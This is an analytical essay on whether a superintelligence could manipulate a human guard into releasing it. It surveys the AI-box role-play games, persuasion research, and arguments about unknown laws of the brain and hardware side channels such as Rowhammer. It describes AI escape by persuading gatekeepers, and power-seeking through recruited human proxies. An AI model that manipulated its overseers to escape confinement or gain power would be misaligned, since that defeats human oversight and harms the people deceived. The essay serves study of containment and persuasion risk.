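# Could a superintelligence control a person through conversation alone? The arguments, the physics and the evidence

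## What it would mean to control someone through words

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including understanding people. Writers on AI risk have often asked whether people could keep such a mind confined to a computer, with no body, money or network access. In the usual version of the question, the AI can exchange written messages with a person but has no other way to affect them.

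Some of these writers think a superintelligence could talk its guard into nearly anything, perhaps by using laws of the brain that nobody yet knows. They point to AI-box games, role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, by text, to release it. Others reply that words act on people only through known physical and psychological mechanisms, which leave no room for mind control. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "controlling someone through words" can mean anything from shifting an opinion about a tax to dictating the movement of an arm.

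### Persuasion, manipulation and mind control

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation means changing what someone believes or does by deception or by exploiting weaknesses, bypassing the person's own judgment. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes the same distinction and does not count deception as persuasion. Manipulation is often covert, and according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most dangerous kind leaves its targets unaware of how or why their judgment is shifting.

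Writers use "persuasion" and "manipulation" in different ways, which causes some confusion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at a belief or a behaviour. In its terms, manipulation is a harmful kind of persuasion, and "rational persuasion" is the benign kind. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The study treats coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, and nudging, which rearranges how the options appear, as related but separate.

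An AI that can only send text can still coerce someone, for example by threatening blackmail, and it can offer bribes. Two people may therefore disagree about how far an AI could get by "talking" only because one pictures an exchange of arguments and the other also pictures threats and bribes.

Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag, or threaten to sulk. Defining manipulation as hidden influence covers gaslighting but not nagging, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Defining it as trickery covers Iago's deception of Othello but leaves out plain peer pressure, while defining it as pressure includes nagging but leaves out Iago. *An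 Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a 2025 book on the subject, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it.

None of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's capacity to deliberate. Mind control, by contrast, would be the ability to make a person do nearly anything the controller chooses, whatever the person's prior wishes. The closest idea in philosophy is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, which means reprogramming all or most of someone's mental states. The idea comes from debates about free will, where philosophers usually imagine it happening through supernatural intervention, direct engineering of the brain or radical indoctrination.

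Persuasion and manipulation are means of influence, while mind control is a degree of success by any means. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often an AI model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. They found that the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the amount of change, so frequent flattery and lying by a model are not enough to show that it has much power over anyone. An AI could also have something close to mind control without any visible trick, if it could convince any person of any belief using only what looked to that person like good reasons. Those reasons could no longer have much to do with the truth.

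### A scale of five levels

A forum post on "superpersuasion" sorts the possibilities into five levels. Its author wrote it in a day to prompt debate, but the levels are useful for comparing degrees of control.

1. Subhuman. The AI can convince someone of a well-supported idea that it is explaining, but could not talk them into taking it on a romantic getaway.
2. Ordinary human. It persuades about as well as the best car salesman at a local dealership.
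3. Charismatic leader. It matches the most persuasive people in history, and can bring someone to devote their life to a cause they would not have chosen.
4. Hypnotic. It goes well beyond the most persuasive humans, though not without limit. This level has two halves. In 4a the AI works like a charismatic leader who addresses a great many people at once, with a pitch tailored to each. In 4b it gets a person to do some things they "would never normally do", by means that look incomprehensible.
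5. Arbitrary control of behaviour. The AI plays a noise and the listener's arm moves an inch to the left; it plays another and the listener picks up an axe.

The author thinks AI has already reached level 1 and would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible. The author is more doubtful about level 5, but sees room for argument about the levels below it.

The scale combines several things that can vary separately, so its steps are less uniform than the numbering suggests. Going from level 2 to level 3 means more power over one person, while going from level 3 to 4a may only add more people and better coordination among them, without more power over any one of them. The famous leaders at level 3 also persuaded only some people, in some places, some of the time.

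### Which person, which act, how much talk

The words that do the damage are "some", "any" and "every". Logicians call them quantifiers, and they fix how many cases a claim covers.

Controlling some useful person is much easier than controlling any given person. *slightly super persuasion will do*, another forum post, argues that an AI seeking power would not need to sway everybody. It could pick several human proxies, drop those who made no progress, and aim in particular at the heads of AI companies. One commenter objects that evolution has long selected people for persuasiveness, so superhuman skill may come later in persuasion than in mathematics. Another points out that cult leaders such as Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words. Neither objection affects the logical point that being able to choose the target makes the task easier.

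The act matters as much, and so does who chooses it. Control is easiest when the persuader can settle for something the listener is already half inclined to do. It is harder when the act is fixed in advance, and hardest when the persuader must be able to get the listener to do anything at all.

Claims about control through words also differ in how much talk they assume. The economist Bryan Caplan famously denies that any ten words would make him kill himself. A person could accept that and still fear what six months of daily conversation might do. trevor1, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that some combination of about 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could generate it. This claim involves a short text and a large audience, but it concerns only one conclusion and allows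 the text to fail with up to 70% of people.

The last variable is the listener. A lonely user who comes back every evening for advice is in a different position from a guard who knows that the AI is trying to escape. Many people will not be listening at all. Simon regards persuasiveness as the "easy" part and getting someone's attention as the difficult one.

AI companies also had to choose quantifiers when they defined which capabilities would worry them. Under OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, a model would cross the "Critical" threshold for persuasion if its output could bring "almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their own "natural interest" (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company later stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, for reasons Zvi found unpersuasive.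 Google, by contrast, added a category for "harmful manipulation". It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes this capability level as exploratory.

| Claim | Which people | Which acts | How much talk | What listener |
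|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short text for a cause (trevor1) | more than 30% | accepting one moral conclusion | 50–200 words | unstated |
| Enough proxies to gain power (*slightly super persuasion will do*) | some, picked for usefulness | helping the AI | years, if need be | often receptive |
| Google's "harmful manipulation" (Axios) | people in certain high-stakes contexts | substantial changes in belief and behaviour | unstated | unstated |
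| OpenAI's 2023 "Critical" threshold (Zvi) | almost anyone | acting on a belief against their own interest | unstated, possibly interactive | unstated |
| Mind control | any person | nearly any act | unstated | any, forewarned or not |

A little notation makes the differences exact. Write D(p, a, w) for "person p does act a because of the words w". Then:

- For some p and some a there is a w such that D(p, a, w). Anyone who has ever asked for the salt has proved this.
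- For every p there is some a, and some w, such that D(p, a, w). Everybody will do something on request. This is nearly as trivial.
- For every p and every a there is a w such that D(p, a, w). This is mind control, or at least what mind control would require.
- For every a there is a w such that, for every p, D(p, a, w). Here a single spell for each act works on the whole of humanity. Mind control does not need anything so strong, since the controller could use different words for each person.

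The second line does not imply the third, but the two are easy to confuse. "Everyone has fallen for something" is true and sounds much like "someone could make anyone fall for anything". For a conversation rather than a single message, w should stand for a policy, a rule that picks each message based on the person's last reply.

### Physicalism, supervenience and reduction

People arguing about what words can do to a brain often use three terms from philosophy. Physicalism is the view that everything about a person, including thought, is either physical or determined by physical facts. Physicalists accept that beliefs, promises and courts of law exist. They hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) puts it, that such things are physical or at least bear an important relation to the physical.

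The usual candidate for that relation is supervenience. Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level ones when the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level ones differ too. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this with a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point, so two pictures cannot differ in symmetry without differing in a dot somewhere. If the mental supervenes on the physical, nobody can change their mind without some physical change. The reverse need not hold, since two people might feel the same pain with different electrochemical activity in their brains.

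Supervenience is a weak commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), almost everyone accepts some version of it for the mind, even a dualist in the tradition of Descartes, who holds that mind and body are distinct substances. Supervenience also explains very little. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a supervenience thesis states a constraint without saying what enforces it.

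Reduction is a stronger claim. If thoughts reduce to brain states, then brain states are more basic and thoughts are nothing over and above them. On many accounts of reduction, brain states must also explain thoughts. Reduced things normally stay real, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains. Heat, for example, is still real even though physicists have traced it to the motion of molecules. Doctors who replaced possession with mental illness did away with demons altogether, but most philosophers distinguish this kind of elimination from reduction. Some physicalists reject reduction. They hold that every particular fear is a physical event, but that the general kind "fear" matches no kind in physics or physiology.

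Suppose a man would open a certain door if he were in a particular state of mind. Given supervenience, some physical state of the man and his surroundings goes with that state of mind, and any words that bring him to it must do so by changing something physical. It does not follow that such words exist, because supervenience ties mental states to physical ones at a given moment and does not determine which states he can reach from his current one by reading. Nor does it determine the level at which a would-be controller should work. A con artist can exploit greed, trust and embarrassment without knowing any neuroscience. Someone who knew the position of every particle in the victim's head might still not understand his psychology well enough to make use of it.

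### Possible, findable, achievable

"Could a superintelligence do it?" can be read in at least three ways. An outcome is possible in principle if some sequence of words would lead this person, as they now are, to do the act. It is findable by search if some procedure would pick out that sequence using information and computing power that the AI could really have. It is achievable in practice if the AI could also bring about the outcome with this person, over this channel, in the time available.

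Encryption shows that something can be known to exist and still be very hard to find. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key has a key that opens it, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates, far too many to try one by one. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows even more ten-word messages, about 10⁴³, though most are gibberish. These counts alone don't rule out a clever search, because people who write good letters also find rare strings among an enormous number of possibilities, and they do it without listing the alternatives.

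A search does need some way to score its candidates, though. An attacker with a copy of an AI model can run thousands of inputs through it and keep those that come closest to producing the response they want. With a human target, the AI has to test its candidates either on a model of that person good enough to stand in for them, or on the person directly. But people remember failed attempts, so each one changes the listener and may put a willing one on guard.

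In feedback steering, the AI chooses each message based on the last reply, without predicting the whole conversation in advance. This makes the search easier, because the AI has to find only the next step and can correct its mistakes as it goes. But the method depends on the person's replies, and the person can stop replying.

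## The AI-box games: people playing a machine that asks to be released

In an AI-box game, one player takes the part of an AI that asks to be released, and the other, the gatekeeper, decides whether to release it. The gatekeeper must keep replying for a fixed time, usually two hours, whereas people can usually leave a conversation they dislike. For more than twenty years, people have cited these games as evidence of what a superintelligence could do to its guards, although nearly all the players were human and they have kept most of the conversations secret.

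### How the games began

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, in 2002, against people from mailing lists where enthusiasts discussed the future of AI. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which announced the results, begins with an argument that readers of the list had probably heard. One person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. Another answers that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than a human, would simply convince them to let it out. The first person cannot imagine any words that would do this, and points out that a human can always say no. The second then offers to play the AI, with the first as gatekeeper, and to pay $10 if the gatekeeper holds out.

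Yudkowsky wrote the rules to reflect two opposed claims. The AI's side claims that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The gatekeeper claims to be unable to imagine how even a transhuman AI could get someone to release it if that person had firmly decided not to.

Because these claims are not exact opposites, a single release by a confident gatekeeper weakens the gatekeeper's claim much more than it supports the AI's. The gatekeeper has learned that they predicted their own behaviour badly, but typing a phrase in a game is a long way from losing control of one's mind. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave the narrower aim when a list member asked what the games would prove. People kept saying that they could not imagine anything that would convince them against their will, and he said the games would show that they were wrong.

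The first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full set of rules afterwards, and says he had followed the ones for the AI player from the start.

Several of the rules make the AI player's job harder. The AI player may promise anything inside the story but may not offer or threaten anything real. The only real money is a stake that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so it does not count if the AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing the words or into accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, may drop out of character, and settles any dispute about the rules.

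Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, and the AI can still win after that if the gatekeeper goes on listening. The gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and may not consult friends. The AI player also decides what happens in the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer or asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the cure has been delivered or that the week has passed. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

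### The results

Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002, with $10 at stake. David McFadzean was the second, in July, for $20. Both let Yudkowsky out and confirmed it in signed messages. In MIRI's transcript of *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky says the second gatekeeper had seen the first result and still believed that not even a superintelligence could persuade him to let it out. Yudkowsky told the list that McFadzean's game lasted about four hours because McFadzean was willing to keep listening after the required two.

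Three more games followed for much larger stakes. *Shut up and do the impossible!*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, describes people offering thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, to anyone who could talk them into a release. These gatekeepers seemed more curious than convinced that they couldn't be persuaded. Yudkowsky checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped playing, having disliked "the person I turned into when I started to lose". The essay's only hint about method is that there was no clever trick and that Yudkowsky "just did it the hard way".

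Others took up the game. The forum thread *The AI Box Experiment* mentions someone else who succeeded as the AI in 2002. A reader elsewhere, who called their own memory extremely fallible, recalled a series of games in which every gatekeeper gave in except a fundamentalist Christian, who refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. Other readers thought the same person had played the AI in these games.

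A forum member called Tuxedage played the best-documented series of games, losing the first as the AI in January 2013. Later that year, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported that Tuxedage had won once as gatekeeper, against Fjoelsvider, and once as the AI, against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. Readers then offered so much money for further games that Tuxedage raised the price to $300 a game, plus $450 for a win. Tuxedage lost the next two games as the AI. One was against Alexei, a reader who had offered $300 to a winning AI player and another $300 to charity. Alexei had to leave as soon as the two hours were up, and Tuxedage thought more time might have changed the result. Tuxedage then won two more games and by the end of 2013 gave the record as three wins and three losses, apparently counting only the games as the AI.

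*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gives a detailed account of a game that ended in release. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate called Ra, who played the AI. Datawitch had at first dismissed the idea of a game because losing seemed impossible. They played from separate rooms for about four hours with no money at stake, since $20 meant nothing to Datawitch and Ra could not afford a sum that would. The AI player's account of another game, *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, describes how a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil held out against a specially prepared strategy.

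Games in which a language model plays the AI are much less well documented. A comment under *my brush with superhuman persuasion* recalls a case from January 2023 in which a model persuaded a forum member who had asked it to play an AI girlfriend. That sounds more like attachment to a chatbot than a contest with a determined gatekeeper. In October 2025 someone asked a model to play an AI that wants its freedom, and the model's written reasoning began by identifying the request as role-play.

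### From a human's wins to a superintelligence's

These reports cover fifteen games, not counting the half-remembered series and the games with language models, and the gatekeeper released the AI in eight of them. Those who think a superintelligence could persuade a guard to release it argue that if a clever human can do this in a few hours, a far cleverer mind with more time surely could. That follows only if the releases were genuine, whatever persuaded the players could also persuade a real guard, and persuasive power keeps rising with intelligence until it works on people no human could persuade.

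Eight out of fifteen is almost no guide to how often gatekeepers give in, because the games were not a random sample. Even if Yudkowsky's five games had been one, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In fact, his stated policy in 2002 was to play only people who favoured boxing as a safety measure and could not imagine losing. Gatekeepers who win easily also have little reason to write about it. One reader of Datawitch's post had won easily and not written about it, and wondered how many others had kept quiet. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and called AI wins the exception.

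The size of the stake may also matter. Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones, as we would expect if people resist harder when giving in costs them money. But five games are too few to show this. If his three wins had been spread at random among the five games, there would have been a 30% chance that they included both low-stakes ones.

I find the testimony of the one gatekeeper who gave in with thousands at stake more informative.

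That player later wrote that they had planned not to care about the money because they wanted to see the methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Some of Datawitch's readers were willing to bet on that view. One offered to play gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, putting up at least $10,000 against $1,000. An AI player with more than about a 9% chance of winning should expect to profit from that bet.

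A real guard would have far more than money to lose, but a real AI might also have far more to offer. It might have a working cure for a guard's sick child, while a player can offer only a pretend one. The game therefore leaves out both the guard's best reason to refuse and the AI's best offers, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

The secrecy makes the games harder to interpret. Yudkowsky did not want people to read a transcript and decide that they would never have fallen for it. He had some reason to worry. When pinkgothic published an account of a game, one reader responded that a person truly concerned about a dangerous AI would never do what the gatekeeper did. But the same reader found the account very convincing about what would happen with a boxed AI, so publication had not spoiled the evidence.

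Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper's judgment failed, or whether the gatekeeper took a bribe or thought a release would be good publicity for AI safety. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone. One of Datawitch's readers suggested that a trusted third party could read each log and report whether any of this had happened. Something similar has happened once, when a person who had read the log of Tuxedage's game with SoundLogic confirmed that it followed the rules. Datawitch keeps their own log private because they said things to Ra that they would not have said in public.

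Everyone also knew it was a game. In 2002 the cryptographer Hal Finney asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and proposed that other people question them in public beforehand. Yudkowsky liked the idea. A reader raised the same problem with Datawitch, asking how the result could show what a frightened guard would do when Datawitch knew that letting Ra out would not unleash anything on the world.

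Datawitch answered that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper than the real job would be. The gatekeeper has to resist a human for two hours, while a real guard might have to resist a superintelligence every working day. Datawitch considers the AI players' wins under these handicaps at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could talk its way out. That seems about right, though the game wasn't a test for Datawitch, who was certain of the conclusion beforehand and says that winning would not have changed much. Yudkowsky took a stricter line in 2002, writing that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, "that would have been a fair answer to the question".

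Critics often bring up prisons. One of Datawitch's readers remarked that prisoners and their guards play something like the box game a million times a day, and the prisoners nearly always lose. The piece that sets out the five-level scale of persuasion makes the same comparison and concludes that a human-level intelligence is not too hard to keep in a box. Another reader, who worked in a hospital system, objected that escapes do happen, and recalled two alerts about prisoners who had slipped away from their escorts during treatment. But those prisoners got away without persuading their escorts to release them.

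The comparison with prisons is good evidence that ordinary people rarely talk their way past guards who have a job to lose. It is weaker evidence of how well one person resists alone, because guards have colleagues and procedures and can walk away from a prisoner who will not stop talking. The box game forbids all of that. This suggests that a sensible box would have several gatekeepers, none of whom could open it alone. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants that others might try.

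Even a low success rate could matter if the AI had many chances. If each conversation independently had a 1% chance of ending in release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Guards who compared notes would make the attempts less independent, and an AI that expected punishment for a failed attempt might not try.

Several of Datawitch's readers pointed out that companies now routinely connect their models to the internet, which may make the box game look dated. One of them replied that people still read a model's output and decide whether it is fit for release, and that they probably overrate their own resistance to persuasion.

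These games don't demonstrate anything close to mind control. The players agree in advance on a single act, release, which takes a few keystrokes and hurts nobody. Tuxedage, who had more practice than most, did not believe there was an easy, universal trigger for controlling people. He thought the AI player had to look for a difficult one specific to the opponent. Trials such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) avoid much of the selection problem by assigning people to persuaders at random, but they also measure effects well short of control.

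### "I can always just say no"

When people on another forum heard about the first games, one of them pointed out that a gatekeeper could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. As logic this is right. Under Yudkowsky's rules a gatekeeper who answers every message with a refusal cannot lose. (Tuxedage disliked this so much that the Tuxedage version of the rules bans both multitasking and one-letter replies.)

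People who think the AI could win don't deny that the gatekeeper can refuse. In the dialogue that launched the games, the reply is that the AI "would make you want to let it out", so refusing works only as long as the gatekeeper wants to refuse.

Datawitch, playing the guard, planned to keep refusing even after admitting that the AI was right, if it came to that, and to break character as needed. Datawitch still gave in, well after the two-hour mark, when ending the conversation would have won the game. When asked later, Datawitch said the AI player's approach would work a second time, and faster. SoundLogic, by contrast, reconsidered and no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, describing it as a "let the AI out of the box phase". With a real AI, even a temporary change of mind might be enough for a lasting escape, since the guard could not count on getting it back into the box.

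Yudkowsky has two further replies to the refuser. One, in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, is that people who cannot think of an argument that would convince them have only failed to find one so far. This is correct, but it doesn't show that such an argument exists.

The other reply is that the refuser's confidence is itself a belief that someone else can influence. A man who is sure that no words could move him will see no danger in talking to the AI for as long as he likes, and no need for other precautions. An AI that wanted more time with him would benefit from this confidence, and could steer the conversation to strengthen it. He would feel that he was resisting the AI while he was adopting the belief it had chosen for him.

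This is a sensible warning against complacency, and it gives a guard a reason to limit the conversation instead of relying on willpower. But it doesn't show that the guard would release the AI, because a man who wrongly believes himself immune may keep talking for months and still say no every time. And if giving in shows that the AI has control, while holding out shows that the AI wanted the man to feel strong, then no behaviour could count against the argument.

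Parts of the reply can still be tested. Researchers could recruit gatekeepers, record their confidence, and randomly assign some to a conversation designed to raise it. If Yudkowsky is right, the more confident group should accept fewer precautions, talk for longer, and perhaps release the AI more often. The existing games cannot settle this. Confident gatekeepers such as McFadzean and Datawitch lost, but others say they won easily, and nobody varied the gatekeepers' confidence experimentally.

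Such an experiment would test only the persuaders available to researchers. If the confident group did as well as everyone else, a believer could still say that a superintelligence would have succeeded. In the 2018 conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky supports that belief with claims that the games could not establish. He argues that people cannot list all the states their own minds can enter, and that a superintelligence might exploit unknown laws of the brain, much as an air conditioner relies on laws that would baffle a medieval visitor.

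## The argument from unknown laws of the brain

In a conversation with Sam Harris that MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagines explaining to people in the Middle Ages how to cool a room. Wet towels would make sense to them, because evaporating water cools a towel much as sweat cools skin, but a drawing of a modern air conditioner would not. The air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot. The gas releases this heat outdoors and turns to liquid, which then flows into a low-pressure pipe, where it evaporates, turns very cold and absorbs heat from the room. A medieval observer who did not know how pressure affects temperature could study every part of the drawing and have no more reason to trust it than to trust a pentagram.

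Yudkowsky thinks people are in the same position with their own brains. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A plan can work because of laws that an observer does not know. The observer may then fail to see that it would work, even after seeing all of it.
2. The more complicated a system is, and the less people understand it, the more room it leaves for such plans.
3. The brain is enormously complicated, and nobody knows many of the laws that govern it.
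4. A superintelligence would know more of those laws than people do.
5. So it may have ways of acting on a human mind that would look like magic to us, and nobody should assume that a mind is safe from it.

Yudkowsky goes further and calls the idea that human minds are secure "loony". But even if no mind is secure, it doesn't follow that anyone could control one. A bank with one careless clerk is not secure, but a thief who finds that clerk still can't make the bank do whatever he likes.

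### Strong uncontainability

Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if its plans rely on facts we do not know, so that we would not expect the plans to work even if we saw them. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts this with a milder kind of unpredictability. To predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person would have had to play at least as well as it did. But a good player who saw its plan could check it on a board because the rules of chess are known, whereas the medieval observer has no way to check the drawing. The entry also notes that an AI can surprise people without being smarter than they are, if it searches among options that people rarely consider.

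An agent may be strongly uncontainable in one domain and not in another. At tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Arbital notes an exception, because the computer playing the game is part of a world more complex than the game. The AI might turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

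Yudkowsky lists arguments on both sides. In favour, he argues that human psychology seems very complicated and has many unknown pathways, and that new ways to exploit it have often surprised people. He also argues that the people of the tenth century could not have contained those of the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain, and asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

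One counterargument is that people understand some domains well enough to set firm limits on what is possible. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions and where those rules come from, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The other counterargument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, aliens would probably have reached us by now, so their absence is weak evidence of limits on what even the most advanced minds can do.

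Both counterarguments are weak when applied to brains. Nobody understands psychology as well as chemists understand chemistry, and an alien with total power over human minds would not necessarily leave signs that astronomers could see.

The appeal to history also has a weakness. If people in both centuries had the same kind of brain, then people in the twentieth century could build air conditioners because of accumulated observation and experiment, not greater intelligence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes a similar objection from Pinker, a psychologist, who argues that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replies that AI models have plainly become more intelligent and will at some point pass humans. That seems right, but intelligence alone does not supply measurements of a brain.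 A confined AI might have read every neuroscience paper and noticed patterns that researchers missed, and still lack the result of the one experiment needed to determine which of several plausible laws is true. Yudkowsky makes a large assumption when he takes step 4 for granted in the conversation with Harris.

Yudkowsky leaves open whether we would be like the medieval observer, who could have learned about pressure and temperature in an afternoon or two, or like a chimpanzee, which could not learn about them at all. If we are like the medieval observer, strong uncontainability is partly temporary, and each discovery about the brain would also help people guard it.

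### Which laws are unknown?

"Laws we don't know" could mean at least three things:

- New fundamental physics, such as an undiscovered force that affects neurons.
- Unknown consequences of known physics. Physicists may know every particle and force involved and still not know what a system as complicated as a brain will do when something pushes it in an unusual way.
- Unknown regularities of psychology, meaning patterns in how people think and choose that nobody has noticed yet. Someone could state and use these without mentioning neurons at all.

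The air conditioner best illustrates unknown consequences of known physics. The link between pressure and temperature follows from how huge numbers of molecules move, so it is not a fundamental law. But the medieval observer knew neither the link nor the underlying physics, so readers can easily take the story to mean that there is new physics to discover.

Yudkowsky seems to have new physics in mind when he asks whether ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. He is more careful in the conversation with Harris, where he grants that we can call some things physically impossible if our model of the universe is correct, and says the danger lies in complicated systems that people understand poorly. His claim about the brain therefore doesn't depend on new physics. His point that people have exploited human psychology in surprising ways requires only that psychology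 has regularities we don't know about.

This affects which objections could count against him. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that we already know the physics underlying everyday life. Carroll's argument, if sound, would rule out only undiscovered forces and particles.

An exploit that used unknown consequences of known physics would act on neurons more or less regardless of what the message meant, as flashing lights can when they trigger a seizure. One of Yudkowsky's readers, for example, could not rule out that the right images would make neurons produce chemicals that assemble into viruses or prions, until the AI controlled the cells of the viewer's body. Nobody has shown that any step in this chain can happen. If we accept a possibility as open until someone disproves it, we have to accept almost anything that conserves energy.

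Unknown regularities of psychology are much more plausible. Con artists exploited some regularities long before psychologists described them, and there are surely more to find. But the ones we know are mostly tendencies. Suppose an AI discovered that people who have just corrected a small mistake become twice as likely to accept the next thing they hear. That would be valuable to a manipulator, but plenty of people would still say no.

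### A quiz show about what is impossible

Yudkowsky makes his best case for unknown consequences of known physics in a quiz-show dialogue. He wrote it in 2024 while drafting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but left it out of the book. He must have posted it after 4 May 2026, because a list of his forum posts up to that date does not include it. In the dialogue, two contestants, Soberskeptic and Oldhand, guess whether a superintelligence could do various things. Most of the correct answers are based on things that people, or in one case algae, have already done.

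Security researchers have recovered a 378-bit encryption key from a Samsung phone by filming a power light with an iPhone. The light was on a pair of speakers plugged into the USB hub that was charging the phone. The steps of the encryption draw slightly different amounts of power depending on the key, and the light's brightness changes to match. Sixty frames a second would be far too slow to follow these changes, but the camera records each frame row by row, so it can sample the light much more often. The phone had to keep using the key for about an hour. Soberskeptic finds it absurd that a superintelligence could read a device's secret key by filming a power light, while Oldhand gives it a 10% chance for a device picked at random.

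A program could still send messages out of a computer after someone has removed its wifi chip, ports, speakers and lights. Researchers have made a computer broadcast on mobile-phone frequencies by accessing its memory in the right rhythm, although they needed a hacked phone nearby to pick up the signal.

Oldhand does not think a superintelligence can do everything. When the host asks whether it could cross astronomical distances much faster than light, Soberskeptic says that nobody can know. Oldhand says no, because it contradicts physicists' best theories and because, if it were possible, some civilisation would already have spread everywhere. Yudkowsky's host marks Oldhand correct. Several readers objected to the second reason, since life may be so rare that there are no other civilisations.

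Given this concession, Yudkowsky can't fairly be accused of treating superintelligence as magic without limits. He accepts a limit when a well-tested theory sets one and observation agrees with it. In his view, nobody has a theory of the brain that could set such a limit.

The host's last question is what a superintelligence could cause to happen inside a human mind by talking. Yudkowsky has no demonstration of this comparable to the camera or the radio, and he ends by referring the reader to the AI-box games. Soberskeptic has complained from the start that the show would begin with provable examples and then ask everyone to accept stranger claims that nobody can prove. Oldhand answers that people should learn from the examples to stop deciding that something is impossible because they can't immediately see how to do it.

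They are good for correcting that habit, but they are poor evidence of how often something that sounds impossible turns out to be possible, because Yudkowsky chose attacks that had worked. Security researchers must also have had many clever ideas that failed, which a quiz like this would leave out.

The camera and the radio are also limited as analogies because both get information out of a machine without making it do anything new. The human counterpart would be something like judging a guard's mood from how fast he types, which might help a manipulator a good deal but does not make the guard do anything. Rowhammer is the security example that comes closest to control.

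### How Rowhammer gets around a proof

Suppose engineers have proved that a program never writes to a certain region of a computer's memory. A machine has checked the proof, which also covers the rest of the software and the hardware down to the layout of the transistors. Soberskeptic is sure that a superintelligence running inside that program could not change that region, since nobody can violate a valid proof, but Oldhand disagrees.

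Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit tightly packed in rows. If a program accesses one row over and over at high speed, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighboring rows that the program never writes to, an effect known as Rowhammer. If one of the flipped bits helps record who has permission to do what, an attacker can use it to take over the machine.

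The engineers' proof is still valid despite Rowhammer. Let A be the assumption that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, and let S be the claim that the program leaves the forbidden region unchanged. The engineers proved A → S (if A, then S). Rowhammer makes A false, so S can be false even though A → S is still true. The proof applies to an idealised memory whose cells never disturb their neighbours, and real chips stop matching that ideal under heavy enough use.

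A gatekeeper who thinks he can always say no makes a similar assumption, that words can change what he does only by giving him reasons he accepts. This can be false when he is tired, flattered or afraid.

It doesn't follow that someone can use the failure to control him. Most random bit flips do nothing useful for an attacker, and many crash the machine. To gain control, the attacker has to flip a particular bit, and the bits that will flip differ from one chip to the next. Rowhammer attackers therefore usually begin by hammering a large stretch of memory to see which bits flip, and then arrange for important data to be stored there. They need to know a lot about the individual chip, and they learn it by experiment.

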